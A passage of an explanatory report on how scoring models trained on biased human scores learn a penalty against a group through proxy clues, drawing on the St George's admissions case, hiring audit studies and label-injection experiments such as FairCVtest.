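# Biased human scores as training labels: how a model learns a penalty against a group, and how the effect is measured

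## Human scores as training labels, and how a penalty gets into them

Many systems that rank people learn from scores that other people gave in the past. For example, an employer might take old job applications and the scores its recruiters gave them, then train a model to give scores close to theirs. If the recruiters marked down one demographic group, a model that copies them well will tend to mark the group down too, including members who are just as competent as everyone else. Computer scientists study this problem as part of algorithmic fairness. Much of the evidence about the human scores comes from economists and sociologists, who have spent decades measuring how employers treat similar applicants from different groups.

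An early, well-documented case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to take over the first reading of applications. *Untold History of AI*, a 2019 magazine history in IEEE Spectrum, puts the number of applicants at about 2,500 a year. The assessors rejected three-quarters of them on their written applications, and about 70 per cent of those interviewed got an offer, so most of the selection happened before the interview. Franglen studied how his colleagues made their choices and wrote rules to imitate them. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors.

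The British Medical Journal editorial *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988; reproduced online by the AI Incident Database) reports that Franglen modified the program until, by 1979, its output had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Inputs like these, which let a person or a program guess group membership, are *group clues*, usually called proxies in the research literature.

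In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which then investigated breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records that the Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988 and that the school accepted the allegations of bias as proven. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Commission found that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and that women lost three points on average.

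In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) describes how he came across the program at work. Walking past an open office, he saw an administrator entering application forms and asked him to change one applicant's details on the screen. Lower scores were better. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman, and the administrator explained that the first score would lead to an interview and the second to a rejection. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the Commission's figures of 15 and 3, though the figure for women was an average, so the exact match may be partly luck. Collier had improvised what researchers now call a *paired test*, in which the tester scores two versions of one application that differ only in the signs of group membership.

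Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. (Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, attributes all 60 to race.) Yet the school looked better than its neighbours, since about 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Younge's explanation is that 37 per cent of the non-white students had come in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill empty places once exam results are out, compared with 11 per cent of the white students. Good grades had won them places after the initial screening had rejected them. The mix of students admitted can therefore look healthy even when the score used to rank applicants contains a large penalty.

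The administrators took the program's match with the panel as proof that it could replace human selectors. But the panel's gradings already contained the penalty, so a program without it would have matched them less closely. IEEE Spectrum also says that the program "agreed" with the panel 90 to 95 per cent of the time. That is different from a correlation of that size, because two sets of grades can rise and fall together and still disagree about who passes. With either measure, the test showed how closely the program matched the selectors and could not have exposed a fault they shared.

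Franglen chose the program's rules and weights himself, so it was not a learning system. He compared its output with human gradings, changed the program and compared again, which resembles training, but a person made every change and other people could read the result. Internal reviewers noticed that name and place of birth carried weight, and Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The Commission later found its evidence in the program, where the deductions were written out. A model that learns from examples may penalize a group without containing any line that names the group and a number of points.

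### Labels, loss and the shortlist

A *label* is the answer that comes with a training example, here usually a score that the model must learn to predict. For a hiring model the examples might be old applications, and the labels recruiters' marks out of 100, or a plain yes or no for whether the applicant got an interview. The model takes in an application and puts out a *predicted score*. A *loss* measures how far the predicted scores lie from the labels. For numerical scores a common choice is the average squared difference:

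L = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the label of candidate i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for that candidate, and n is the number of candidates. Training changes the model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce L.

The formula does not include how good candidate i really is. Suppose two candidates both deserve 70, and a recruiter gives the first 70 and the second 60 because of the second candidate's group. A model that predicts 70 for both has a loss of (0 + 100)/2 = 50. A model that predicts 70 and 60 has a loss of zero, so training favors the model that repeats the recruiter's penalty.

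Once the model is trained, the employer sorts new applicants by predicted score, which gives a *ranking*, and takes the top few as a *shortlist*. The cut-off decides who actually suffers from a penalty. An applicant far above the line survives a deduction of ten points, and an applicant far below it would have failed anyway. Only those who clear the line by less than ten points lose their place. This helps to explain how a deduction as large as 15 points at St George's could coexist with an estimate of at most 60 lost interviews a year, and it means that the size of a penalty and the number of people it shuts out are separate quantities. (The places go to other people, usually candidates just below the line who belong to the favoured group.)

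Employers want to rank applicants by true quality, but the data don't contain it. An employer sees how people perform only if it hires them, and even then it mostly sees a manager's appraisal, which is another human score. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for interview decisions. For each applicant, the data contain a label yᵢ produced by a process that discrimination influenced. Nobody can observe yᵢ*, the label that a process free of discrimination would have produced.

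*Label bias* is a systematic, group-dependent difference between training labels and the quality they are meant to record. A tired recruiter who misjudges everybody by a few points in either direction adds noise, and over many applications these errors largely cancel out in every group. Collecting more labels does not remove label bias, because the errors for one group tend to go in the same direction.

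Researchers who want to study the effect exactly build data in which they know the right answer. They start from a *merit-only score* mᵢ, which they compute from competencies alone, such as education and experience, with no regard to group. They then mark down one group to obtain a *penalised score*:

sᵢ = mᵢ − δ·aᵢ

where aᵢ is 1 if candidate i belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and δ is the *penalty*, the amount by which members score below equally competent others. Papers often call mᵢ the "unbiased" or "blind" score and sᵢ the "biased" score. The merit-only score is not true quality either, since somebody had to decide which competencies count and for how much. Its use is that the difference between the two scores is known to the last decimal, which no set of real hiring records can offer.

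### Where a penalty comes from

The most obvious source of a penalty is a rater who marks a group down, intentionally or not, even if other raters don't. If four recruiters split the applications equally and at random, and one of them takes 20 points off every member of a group, the pooled labels carry an average penalty of five points against that group. A model trained on those labels without knowing which recruiter gave which score can learn only that average.

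A fixed rule can also put a penalty into the scores, without a human rater. From 1982 a program produced the scores at St George's, and anyone who had later trained a model on the school's screening records would have used the output of Franglen's rules as labels. A rule can penalize a group without mentioning it. A formula that deducts points for years out of paid work falls more heavily on women who left a job to raise children, and it amounts to a penalty wherever those years don't predict competence. Unlike a rater, a rule always makes the same deduction for the same facts.

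A penalty is hardest to see when it comes from a stand-in outcome that records quality unequally across groups. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the standard example in Science in 2019. American health systems used a commercial program to identify patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health costs, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients at the same predicted risk. The cost figures were accurate, but they became biased labels when the designers used them to stand for need, even though nobody had scored a patient down.

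Collier's improvised test would have detected a biased rater or a rule that works through names, but not the penalty in the cost figures. Changing the name on a patient's file does not change how much hospitals spent on that patient last year, because the unequal treatment happened before anyone opened the file. A tester who changed only the name would also miss the rule about years out of work. Different sources of a penalty require different evidence, and the evidence on human raters who decide on job applications is by far the most extensive.

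### How large are the penalties that people apply?

Ordinary hiring records cannot show whether recruiters mark a group down, because a recruiter may have seen something that is not in the records. Researchers can avoid this problem with an *audit study*, a field experiment in which they send matched fictitious applications to real decision-makers, assign the signs of group membership at random, and compare the responses.

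The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were far more common among white babies than African-American babies, or the reverse, then dropped any that people in a street survey did not readily associate with the expected race. They typically sent two stronger and two weaker résumés to each advertisement, and randomly chose which one in each pair carried the African-American name.

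Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with African-American names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Most advertisements (83 per cent) produced no callbacks. Of the 220 that produced at least one, 111 produced more for white applicants, 46 produced more for African-American applicants, and 63 produced equal numbers. Each employer saw only four résumés, so some would appear to favour one group by chance, and these counts can't show which employers were prejudiced. A training set drawn from many employers would show a similar pattern, with a clear average penalty against African-American names and a lot of variation around that average.

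Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that a callback is not a job offer, that some employers may not have noticed the names or inferred race from them, and that newspaper advertisements are only one way of finding work. The first limitation matters less here because a callback, though a crude measure of discrimination, is the kind of decision that an employer's database stores and that an employer would use as a label.

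The main evidence on age comes from *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (Neumark, Burn and Button, 2015), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2019. The researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 American cities. The fictitious applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old, and their résumés showed comparable skill. Sariola and colleagues, who later trained classifiers on the data, report that the callback rate was 18 per cent lower in relative terms for the middle-aged applicants than for the young, and 35 per cent lower for the oldest. In absolute terms, employers called back 19 per cent of the young applicants and 14 per cent of the two older groups combined.

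Pooling the numbers also obscures a difference between the sexes. Neumark and colleagues found robust evidence of discrimination against older women, especially those near retirement age, and considerably less evidence of it against older men after correcting for biases that earlier studies had left in. A single δ for "older applicants" would therefore overstate the penalty on men and understate it on women.

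*The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) pools 3,418 estimates from 283 audit studies published between 2000 and 2024, covering more than 1.4 million fictitious applications. Earlier syntheses had mostly found no steady rise or fall in discrimination over the decades, and Lippens tested whether it follows the labour market instead. Discrimination against racial and ethnic minorities in Western Europe, and against older workers, rises when unemployment is high, perhaps because employers with many applicants lose little by rejecting good ones. Lippens found no such pattern for race or gender in North America. An employer that trains a model on decisions from a recession may therefore be training it on a larger penalty than the same recruiters would apply in a boom.

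Discrimination also varies by setting. In *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) compared 2,928 effects from audits of hiring and rental housing. They used the positive response ratio, which is the share of favourable replies in the disadvantaged group divided by the share in the comparison group, so 1 means equal treatment. (For Bertrand and Mullainathan's names, the ratio is 6.45/9.65, or 0.67.) The racial and ethnic gap was about 15 per cent larger in hiring than in renting. But landlords discriminated about 43 per cent more than employers against people of disadvantaged social origin, though the margin of error runs from 13 to 73 per cent.

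Groups that people expect to be marked down are not always marked down. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 American audit studies of gender, with 243,202 applications from 1990 to 2022, and found no statistically significant discrimination overall. The extent of discrimination did vary by type of occupation. An average near zero can arise when employers favour men for some jobs and women for others, and a model trained on records from one occupation will be exposed to that occupation's penalty, regardless of the average. So the existence and direction of a penalty need to be established for each set of labels.

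British medical schools were still not neutral after St George's scrapped its program. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to the country's 28 medical schools in 1990, and found that having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. This is roughly what we would expect if selectors were reacting to the name on the form, much as Franglen's program had.

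### Fixed deductions and flipped labels

The penalty at St George's differs in form from the one in the audit studies. At St George's the label was a number and the penalty was a deduction from it, as in sᵢ = mᵢ − δ·aᵢ, where every member of the group loses the same amount regardless of merit.

In an audit study the label is a yes or a no, and nobody can take 15 points off a yes. The penalty consists instead in turning some members' positive labels into negative ones. If a share ρ of the members who deserve a callback fail to get one because of their group, then

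P(y = 1 | member) = (1 − ρ) · P(y* = 1 | member)

where y* is again the label that a process free of discrimination would have given. Since the résumés in the age experiment were comparable by design, the callback rate of the young applicants can serve as an estimate of the rate that the others should have had. On that assumption ρ is about 0.18 for the middle-aged and 0.35 for the oldest. In the version of the data that Sariola and colleagues use, employers called back 3,587 of 25,532 middle-aged and older applicants. At the young applicants' rate they would have called back about 4,770. Roughly 1,190 labels that should read "yes" therefore read "no", and no record shows which of the 21,945 rejections they are.

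Most members of the group get the same label they would have had without the penalty. A weak applicant whom the employer would have rejected at any age is still rejected, and most strong applicants still get a callback. A fixed deduction, by contrast, makes every label in the group wrong by the same amount.

A cut-off turns a deduction from scores into flipped labels. If a school records only whether each applicant got an interview, deducting δ points from a group's scores flips the label of every member whose merit-only score is above the cut-off by less than δ, and no others. The flipped labels therefore cluster among borderline candidates. If a recruiter instead discards a share of the group's applications without reading them, outstanding candidates are as likely to have their labels flipped as borderline ones.

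Bertrand and Mullainathan's data barely distinguish between the two forms of penalty, and may fit neither. Among the weaker résumés, employers called back 8.5 per cent of white applicants and 6.2 per cent of African-American applicants. Among the stronger ones, the white rate rose to 10.8 per cent. If employers discarded the same share of deserving African-American applicants at both levels, the African-American rate should have risen to about 7.9 per cent. If they deducted a fixed amount from a private score, and those scores follow a bell curve, it should have risen to about 8.0 per cent. The actual rate was 6.7 per cent. That figure comes from about 1,200 résumés, so the shortfall could be chance. It could also mean that the penalty grew with the quality of the résumé, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's own reading suggests, in which case neither a constant δ nor a constant ρ describes what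 the employers did.

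## How a model learns the penalty without being told the group

Employers and universities often withhold gender, race and age from a scoring model, either because the law forbids their use or because leaving them out seems an obvious safeguard. If the labels contain a penalty, this safeguard fails whenever the remaining inputs can be used to guess the group. Researchers in insurance, medical imaging and admissions have each shown why in their own notation. The calculation is short, and is easiest to follow for the fixed deduction sᵢ = mᵢ − δ·aᵢ, with a model that receives an applicant's file xᵢ but not the group aᵢ.

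### Squared error and the average label

A model gives the same prediction to everyone whose inputs are the same. Suppose that k applicants have identical files but different labels, s₁ to sₖ, and that the model predicts some number c for all of them. Their total squared error has two parts:

Σ (c − sⱼ)² = Σ (s̄ − sⱼ)² + k·(c − s̄)²

Here s̄ is the average of the k labels. The first part is the scatter of the labels around s̄, which does not depend on c. The second part is zero only when c equals s̄, so the best prediction is the average label. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general rule that, under squared error, the optimal forecast is the mean of the distribution the forecaster expects.

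Real applications are hardly ever identical, so a model has to pool information from similar ones. With enough data and enough flexibility, its prediction approaches the expected label among people with inputs like these:

ŷ(x) = E[s | x]

Now substitute the penalised score for s. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

E[s | x] = E[m | x] − δ·E[a | x]

Since a is 1 for members of the penalised group and 0 for everyone else, its average is the share of members among people with these inputs. That share is also the probability that a person with these inputs belongs to the group. Writing q(x) for this probability gives

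ŷ(x) = E[m | x] − δ·q(x)

The model subtracts the penalty multiplied by q(x), the probability of group membership. It does this without receiving the group as an input or computing q(x) in a separate step.

Insurers face the same problem when the law bars them from using gender. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, consider an "unawareness price", the best prediction of a customer's claims from everything except the protected attribute. They show that it equals the average of the prices an insurer would set knowing the attribute, weighted by the probability of each value of the attribute given the other inputs. The price therefore includes an inference about the customer's gender, even if nobody at the company makes one. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*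 (2025) adds that this inference does no harm if claims do not depend on the attribute once the other inputs are known, because it then has no effect on the price. In the hiring formula, this is the case where δ is zero.

### Two equally competent candidates

Suppose two candidates each have a merit-only score of 0.60, and the training labels mark women down by 0.10. The first candidate's file contains details that appear mostly in women's files, and nine in ten people with such a file are women. One in ten people with a file like the second candidate's are women. The model predicts 0.60 − 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.51 for the first candidate and 0.60 − 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.59 for the second.

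| What the inputs reveal | First candidate | Second candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender itself (a woman, then a man) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Clues that suggest a woman with probability 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Nothing about gender (half the applicants are women) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

Removing the gender field but leaving the clues reduces the gap by only a fifth. When the inputs contain no clues, every applicant loses 0.05. A uniform deduction doesn't change the ranking, although it could still matter to an employer who uses a fixed pass mark. The clues affect how much each applicant loses, but the average deduction is 0.05 in every row of the table because it always equals the penalty times the share of women.

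How much of the penalty each applicant receives depends on their file. One in ten people with the first kind of file is a man, and he gets 0.51, the same as the women with that kind of file. A woman with the second kind of file gets 0.59 and escapes nearly all of the penalty. If half of the applicants have each kind of file, women average 0.518 and men 0.582. This gap of 0.064 is smaller than the gap of 0.08 between the two kinds of file, because some of the people who lose points are men. When the groups are equally competent, the average gap as a fraction of δ is the variance of q(x) divided by p(1 − p), where p is the share of women. Here that is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. A comparison of average scores by gender will therefore understate how many points an applicant loses for having a female-looking file.

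The example assumes that the files fully record competence, so E[m | x] is 0.60 for both candidates. If they record it only partly, a clue can also shift this first term, which is a separate cause of a gap.

The same averaging works for labels of yes and no. Models for such labels usually train on *cross-entropy*, a loss which, like squared error, is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency of "yes" among people with those inputs. If discrimination turns a share ρ of the group's deserved positives into negatives, and people with the same file are equally deserving whatever their group, then

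P(y = 1 | x) = P(y* = 1 | x) · (1 − ρ·q(x))

The deduction is now proportional to the candidate's chances. The estimate of ρ for the oldest applicants in the age experiment is 0.35. At that value, if a résumé points to an older applicant with probability 0.9, a candidate who deserves a 19 per cent chance of a callback gets a prediction of 13 per cent, and one who deserves 80 per cent gets 55 per cent. So with flipped labels the strongest candidates in the group lose the most, at least in absolute terms.

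### When the loss is absolute error

Some models train on the average absolute difference between prediction and label, |ŷ − s|, which is less sensitive to a few extreme labels. Gneiting explains that the best prediction under this loss is the median. The consequence for a learned penalty, given below, is derived from this result, not from an experiment.

Keep the merit-only score of 0.60 and the penalty of 0.10, but make the clue weak, so that the two files suggest a woman with probability 0.6 and 0.4. Squared error gives 0.54 and 0.56, a gap of 0.02. Now suppose that raters are very consistent, and that the labels scatter around their proper values with a standard deviation σ of only 0.01. The labels that go with the first file then form two tight clusters, one around 0.50 for the women and one around 0.60 for the men. Sixty per cent of the labels are in the lower cluster, so the median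 is there too. For q above one half and small σ, the prediction is approximately

ŷ ≈ m − δ + σ·Φ⁻¹(1/(2q))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With q = 0.6 this comes to 0.51. For the second file the median is in the upper cluster, at 0.59. The gap is 0.08, four times as large as with squared error, from the same labels and the same clue. As σ shrinks towards zero the gap approaches the full 0.10, however slightly the two probabilities differ from one half.

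Training with absolute error can also produce a smaller deduction than training with squared error. Suppose that women make up a fifth of the applicants, and that some detail in a file doubles the odds that the applicant is a woman. The probability rises from 0.20 to 0.33, still well below one half. A model trained with squared error deducts 0.033 from such a file, while one trained with absolute error deducts less than 0.01. Under absolute error, the deduction depends on whether group members are the majority among people with similar files.

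The two losses give clearly different results only when the labels are consistent. If σ is 0.10, as large as the penalty, the two clusters merge and absolute error gives 0.539 and 0.561, almost the same as squared error. σ includes all the variation in labels among people with the same inputs, including differences in competence that the inputs don't record. Human scores of real applications probably vary enough to keep the two losses close, but scores from a fixed rule, such as those from the program at St George's, may not.

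### How training builds a group detector

The model ends up using a guess about gender, even though no example is marked "woman" or "man", because the guess reduces the loss. In the squared-error example, a model that ignores the clues predicts 0.55 for everybody and is off by 0.05 each time, so its average loss is 0.0025. A model that uses the clues still makes errors, since some people's files are misleading, but its average loss is δ²·q(1 − q), or 0.0009. A model given everyone's gender would have a loss of zero.

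Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The labels carry information about gender because they are systematically lower for women than the rest of the file would suggest. Any internal quantity that happens to be slightly higher for women's files than for men's therefore helps the model predict these lower scores, so training strengthens it.

Using the clues reduces the loss by δ² times the variance of q(x), which is 0.0016 in the example. Doubling the penalty therefore makes the reduction four times as large. There is no reduction if there is no penalty and gender is irrelevant to merit once the file is known. The reduction is also small compared with ordinary noise. If raters' scores scatter by 0.10, the total loss falls by about 13 per cent, from 0.0125 to 0.0109, and a model with few training examples might not learn to use the clues.

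Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, looked for such detectors inside networks. They trained some disease classifiers on correctly labelled images, and others after relabelling 25 per cent of the sick patients in one group as healthy. This is an *injection experiment*, which adds a known penalty to the labels and checks how much of it a model trained on them reproduces. They then froze each network and retrained only its last layer as a *probe*, a classifier that tries to predict group membership from a model's internal values. Among the networks trained on biased labels, the probe did better where the images themselves revealed more about the group. There was no significant association among those trained on the original labels.

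Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, found a related effect in networks that trace the outline of an object instead of giving a score. In one experiment, they left the outlines of men's faces unchanged and shrank some of the women's. Training on the biased outlines made the groups easier to separate inside the network. A penalty in the labels thus seems to increase the group information in a network even when the task doesn't involve ranking.

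A network can contain a detector for a group without penalising that group. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that networks learn to recognise attributes that are not part of their training objective. A network trained to tell men from women in photographs also learned to recognise race, including races absent from its training data. Features that are useful for one task are often useful for another. This matters especially for scoring models that take an *embedding* as input, which is a list of numbers that a pre-trained network produces to represent a text or an image. The embedding may separate the groups before the scoring model is trained on any biased scores, in which case the scoring model only has to learn a negative weight for that distinction.

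### Strong clues, weak clues and no clues

The formula implies that a penalty should stay with the group when the inputs identify its members, and spread over everyone when they don't. Medical images are useful for checking this because some identify group members much better than others. Researchers usually measure the difference with the *AUC*, the probability that a classifier gives a higher membership score to a randomly chosen member than to a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Jones and colleagues measured an AUC for sex of 0.64 from retinal photographs and 0.99 from one collection of chest X-rays.

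They compared eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. Where the group's AUC was below 0.9, relabelling a quarter of its sick members caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group and fell further as the AUC rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes the two extremes. If the input contains a perfect clue to the group, the network can learn a separate rule for each group. If it contains no clue, q(x) is the group's share of the population, and everyone receives the same blend of the two rules.

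These accuracy figures probably understate how much of the penalty the networks learned. With a perfect clue and ρ = 0.25, a member's predicted probability of disease falls to three-quarters of its correct value. A classifier that labels people sick when the probability exceeds 0.5 will still classify a clear case correctly, because the probability falls only from about 1 to 0.75. The label changes only for members whose correct probability was between 0.50 and 0.67. A ranking would be affected more, since members would fall behind equally sick people from the other group.

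The clearest contrast comes from Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They trained networks to sort mammograms into dense and less dense breast tissue, and grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly. For comparison, they also divided the images at random into three "pseudo-subgroups" that no network could tell apart. In each experiment they picked one group and relabelled the images of 30 per cent of its patients in the lower of the two dense categories.

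When the mislabelled images came from Fujifilm scanners, which produced under 3 per cent of all the images, the share of dense images that the network recognised fell from 92 to 75 per cent for Fujifilm and changed by less than one percentage point for the other two manufacturers. When the mislabelled images came from a pseudo-subgroup and the researchers set the network's cut-off using correct labels, the rates for all three pseudo-subgroups stayed within a point of one another and of their original values. When the researchers set the cut-off using labels with the same bias, the rate fell from about 91 to about 83 per cent in all three, so the error spread evenly, as the formula predicts.

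One result fits this explanation less well: when Hologic images were mislabelled, the network's internal features shifted for all three manufacturers. The network could also recognise Hologic images perfectly, so the wrong labels should not have affected the other manufacturers' images. Hologic scanners produced 89 per cent of the images, and Stanley and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels were so frequent that the network associated them with the whole dataset. E[s | x] is the best possible prediction, and a trained network can fall short of it, particularly for small groups whose images it processes with features learned mostly from a large group.

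Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, varied the penalty and the clue together. They used five tabular datasets, on topics such as income and credit risk, and two medical image datasets. They biased the labels by changing a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They strengthened the clue by adding an input equal to the group plus random noise and then reducing the noise, and weakened it by removing the inputs that best predicted the group. They kept the test labels free of the injected bias. Biased labels combined with strong clues could do far more harm than having few members of the group in the training data, the problem the fairness literature tends to emphasise. One reason is that the deduction in the formula is a product, δ·q(x), so it needs both factors.

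### A formula for the gap between two versions of a file

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) use the calculation to predict the result of a paired test, then check the prediction on real applications. The test measures the average gap between the model's scores for a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of each file. A positive gap means the male versions score higher on average.

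Their Proposition 2 concerns a model that predicts a label Y + B as well as its inputs allow, where Y is the reference score and B is the amount by which somebody has raised or lowered it. In words and symbols:

gap when trained on Y + B = gap when trained on Y + (E[B | man] − E[B | woman]) × E[π(male version) − π(female version)]

Here π is the probability that a file belongs to a man, given the model's representation of it. The first bracket is the average advantage the labels give men. The last factor, which could be called the manipulation effect, is how far the rewriting moves π. It is close to 1 if the rewriting turns a file that is almost certainly a man's into one that is almost certainly a woman's, and 0 if the representation contains no information about what changed.

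The proof follows the derivation above. The prediction for Y + B is the prediction for Y plus the expected value of B given the file. This expected value is the average of B over the two genders, weighted by their probabilities, which equals E[B | woman] plus the men's advantage times π(x). The term E[B | woman] is the same for both versions of the file, so it cancels in the difference between their predictions.

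This step assumes that once the applicant's gender is known, nothing else in the file carries information about B. Members of the group can still lose different amounts. In the earlier example, only one of the four recruiters marks the group down, but no file shows which recruiter read it, so the proposition still holds, with the average penalty of five points.

This no longer holds if the file shows which members lose points. Suppose raters take 0.20 off women who have had a career break and nothing off other women, and half of the women have had one. The average penalty is still 0.10, but the correct deduction is now q(x)·δ(x), where δ(x) is the average penalty on women with that particular file. A file with a career break and a 0.9 probability of belonging to a woman loses 0.18, and a file without a career break loses nothing. Training then favours detecting women with career breaks over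 detecting women in general. The age experiment suggests a real example, since employers there discriminated mainly against older women. A model trained on their decisions would gain most from recognising age and sex together.

Flipped labels also break the assumption, because only people who deserved a "yes" can lose one. The medical injection experiments are examples, and in the mammogram study the relabelling affected only one category of tissue. In such cases, the single product in Proposition 2 must be replaced by an average over files, whose penalties and probabilities differ. The general lesson about clues still holds, but the size of the gap can no longer be calculated from two numbers.

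### The test on real applications

Isley and colleagues started with 1,112 applications to a large master's program in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had scored them from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these as the merit-only scores, although they came from human judgment. They then added a random amount to each man's score and subtracted a random amount from each woman's. The amounts had an average of b and a standard deviation of 1, and b ranged from 0 to 2.5. Men gained b on average and women lost b, so the penalty δ in this report's notation is 2b, or as much as five points.

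The researchers represented the applications with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model, keeping the first 250 numbers of the embedding for each of the four kinds of document. They added some structured data, such as test scores, but left out gender and the other demographic fields. They then trained a *ridge regression* on these roughly 1,000 inputs. This is a linear model that minimises squared error while keeping its coefficients small. They used the model to make predictions only for applications that were not in its training data.

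To make the paired versions, the researchers used a language model to mark every signal of the applicant's gender in the essays, letters and résumés, including pronouns, titles, words such as "son" and "daughter", gendered job names, and organisations such as fraternities. They then filled in male or female alternatives and replaced the applicant's name with that of a past applicant of the matching gender from the same country. This is much more thorough than changing the name on a résumé, and it directly affects the second factor in the proposition.

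Switching a file from female to male signals raised the predicted probability that the applicant was male by 91 percentage points on average, a manipulation effect of 0.91. A separate model recovered applicants' self-reported gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6 per cent, so the scoring model had almost the same information as a gender field would have given it.

With the unaltered scores there was already a gap of −0.64 points, in women's favour, which the injected penalty cannot explain. The predicted gap at b = 2.5 is therefore

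−0.64 + 2 × 2.5 × 0.91 = 3.91 points

with a margin of roughly 0.6 either way, nearly all of it from the starting gap. Of the five points injected, the model should pass on 4.55. Isley and colleagues give the measured gap as a curve and do not state its value at b = 2.5, but they describe the predicted line as broadly tracking it. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Isley and colleagues had written that the two "almost perfectly match", and the axis of the plot was labelled from −1 to 4 points. A measured gap of just under four points would be consistent with both descriptions.

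The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choice of model nearly guaranteed it. Ridge regression is linear in its labels, so a model fitted to Y + B is almost exactly the sum of a model fitted to Y and a model fitted to B. The revised paper proves a version of the proposition for ridge regression that holds in a finite sample, provided that the leftover variation in B is unrelated to the inputs. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and are not linear in this way, also inherited the penalty but followed the predicted line less closely. The experiment's main contribution is the value of 0.91, which could not be derived algebraically and shows how much information about gender an ordinary text embedding contains.

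That value depends on the embedding. With an open-source alternative, mxbai-embed-large-v1, the manipulation effect was only 0.67, which would pass on 3.35 of the five points, but the AUC for gender was almost as high, at 98.2 per cent. The AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks men and women, whereas the deduction depends on how far apart the probabilities it assigns them are. Two embeddings can therefore have similar AUCs even if one passes on much less of the penalty.

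Isley and colleagues then admitted the 20 per cent of applicants with the highest predicted scores, about 222 people. The share of women among them fell steeply as b rose, and was effectively zero at b = 2.5. This is a larger effect than a four-point gap on a 17-point scale might suggest, because most applicants' true scores lie within a range of seven points, and predicted scores usually vary less than the labels used to train the model. At a gap of 3.9 points, a woman whom the officers had given 17 would compete with men at about 13, and very few people score far enough above a selective cut-off to lose that many points and still be admitted.

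The quality of the admitted group, measured by the officers' original scores, declined along with the share of women, because the model had replaced stronger women with weaker men. The program would not have noticed the decline if it had judged its new students only by the penalised scores, because the men it admitted were the best candidates by that measure.

The officers' scores might already have been biased, so the researchers repeated the experiment using a different outcome, the first-year grades in core quantitative courses of students who had enrolled in 2024. They raised the men's grades and lowered the women's, and the gender balance of the group selected by a model trained on text embeddings again shifted. They also injected an advantage for white applicants, using only domestic applications. Race was somewhat harder to recover from the embeddings than gender, with an AUC of 91.9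 per cent, but the models' selections still reproduced the bias. The race experiment had no paired versions of the files, so it shows how the selected group changed but not how many points a given file lost.

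## FairCVtest: equal competencies, penalised scores and four versions of a recruitment model

Isley and colleagues added their own penalty to admissions officers' scores, but could not rule out that those scores were already biased. Peña, Serna and colleagues had earlier avoided this problem in *Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020) by generating 24,000 fictitious CVs. They scored each CV on its competencies alone, created a second set of scores that penalised one group, and trained small neural networks on both sets. The dataset is called FairCVdb, and the full testbed, which adds the trained models and test procedures, is called FairCVtest.

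FairCVtest is an early example of the injection experiment in recruitment, and researchers still use its data. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) studied two language models with it in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) compared nine text embeddings with it in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*.

### The CVs and their scores

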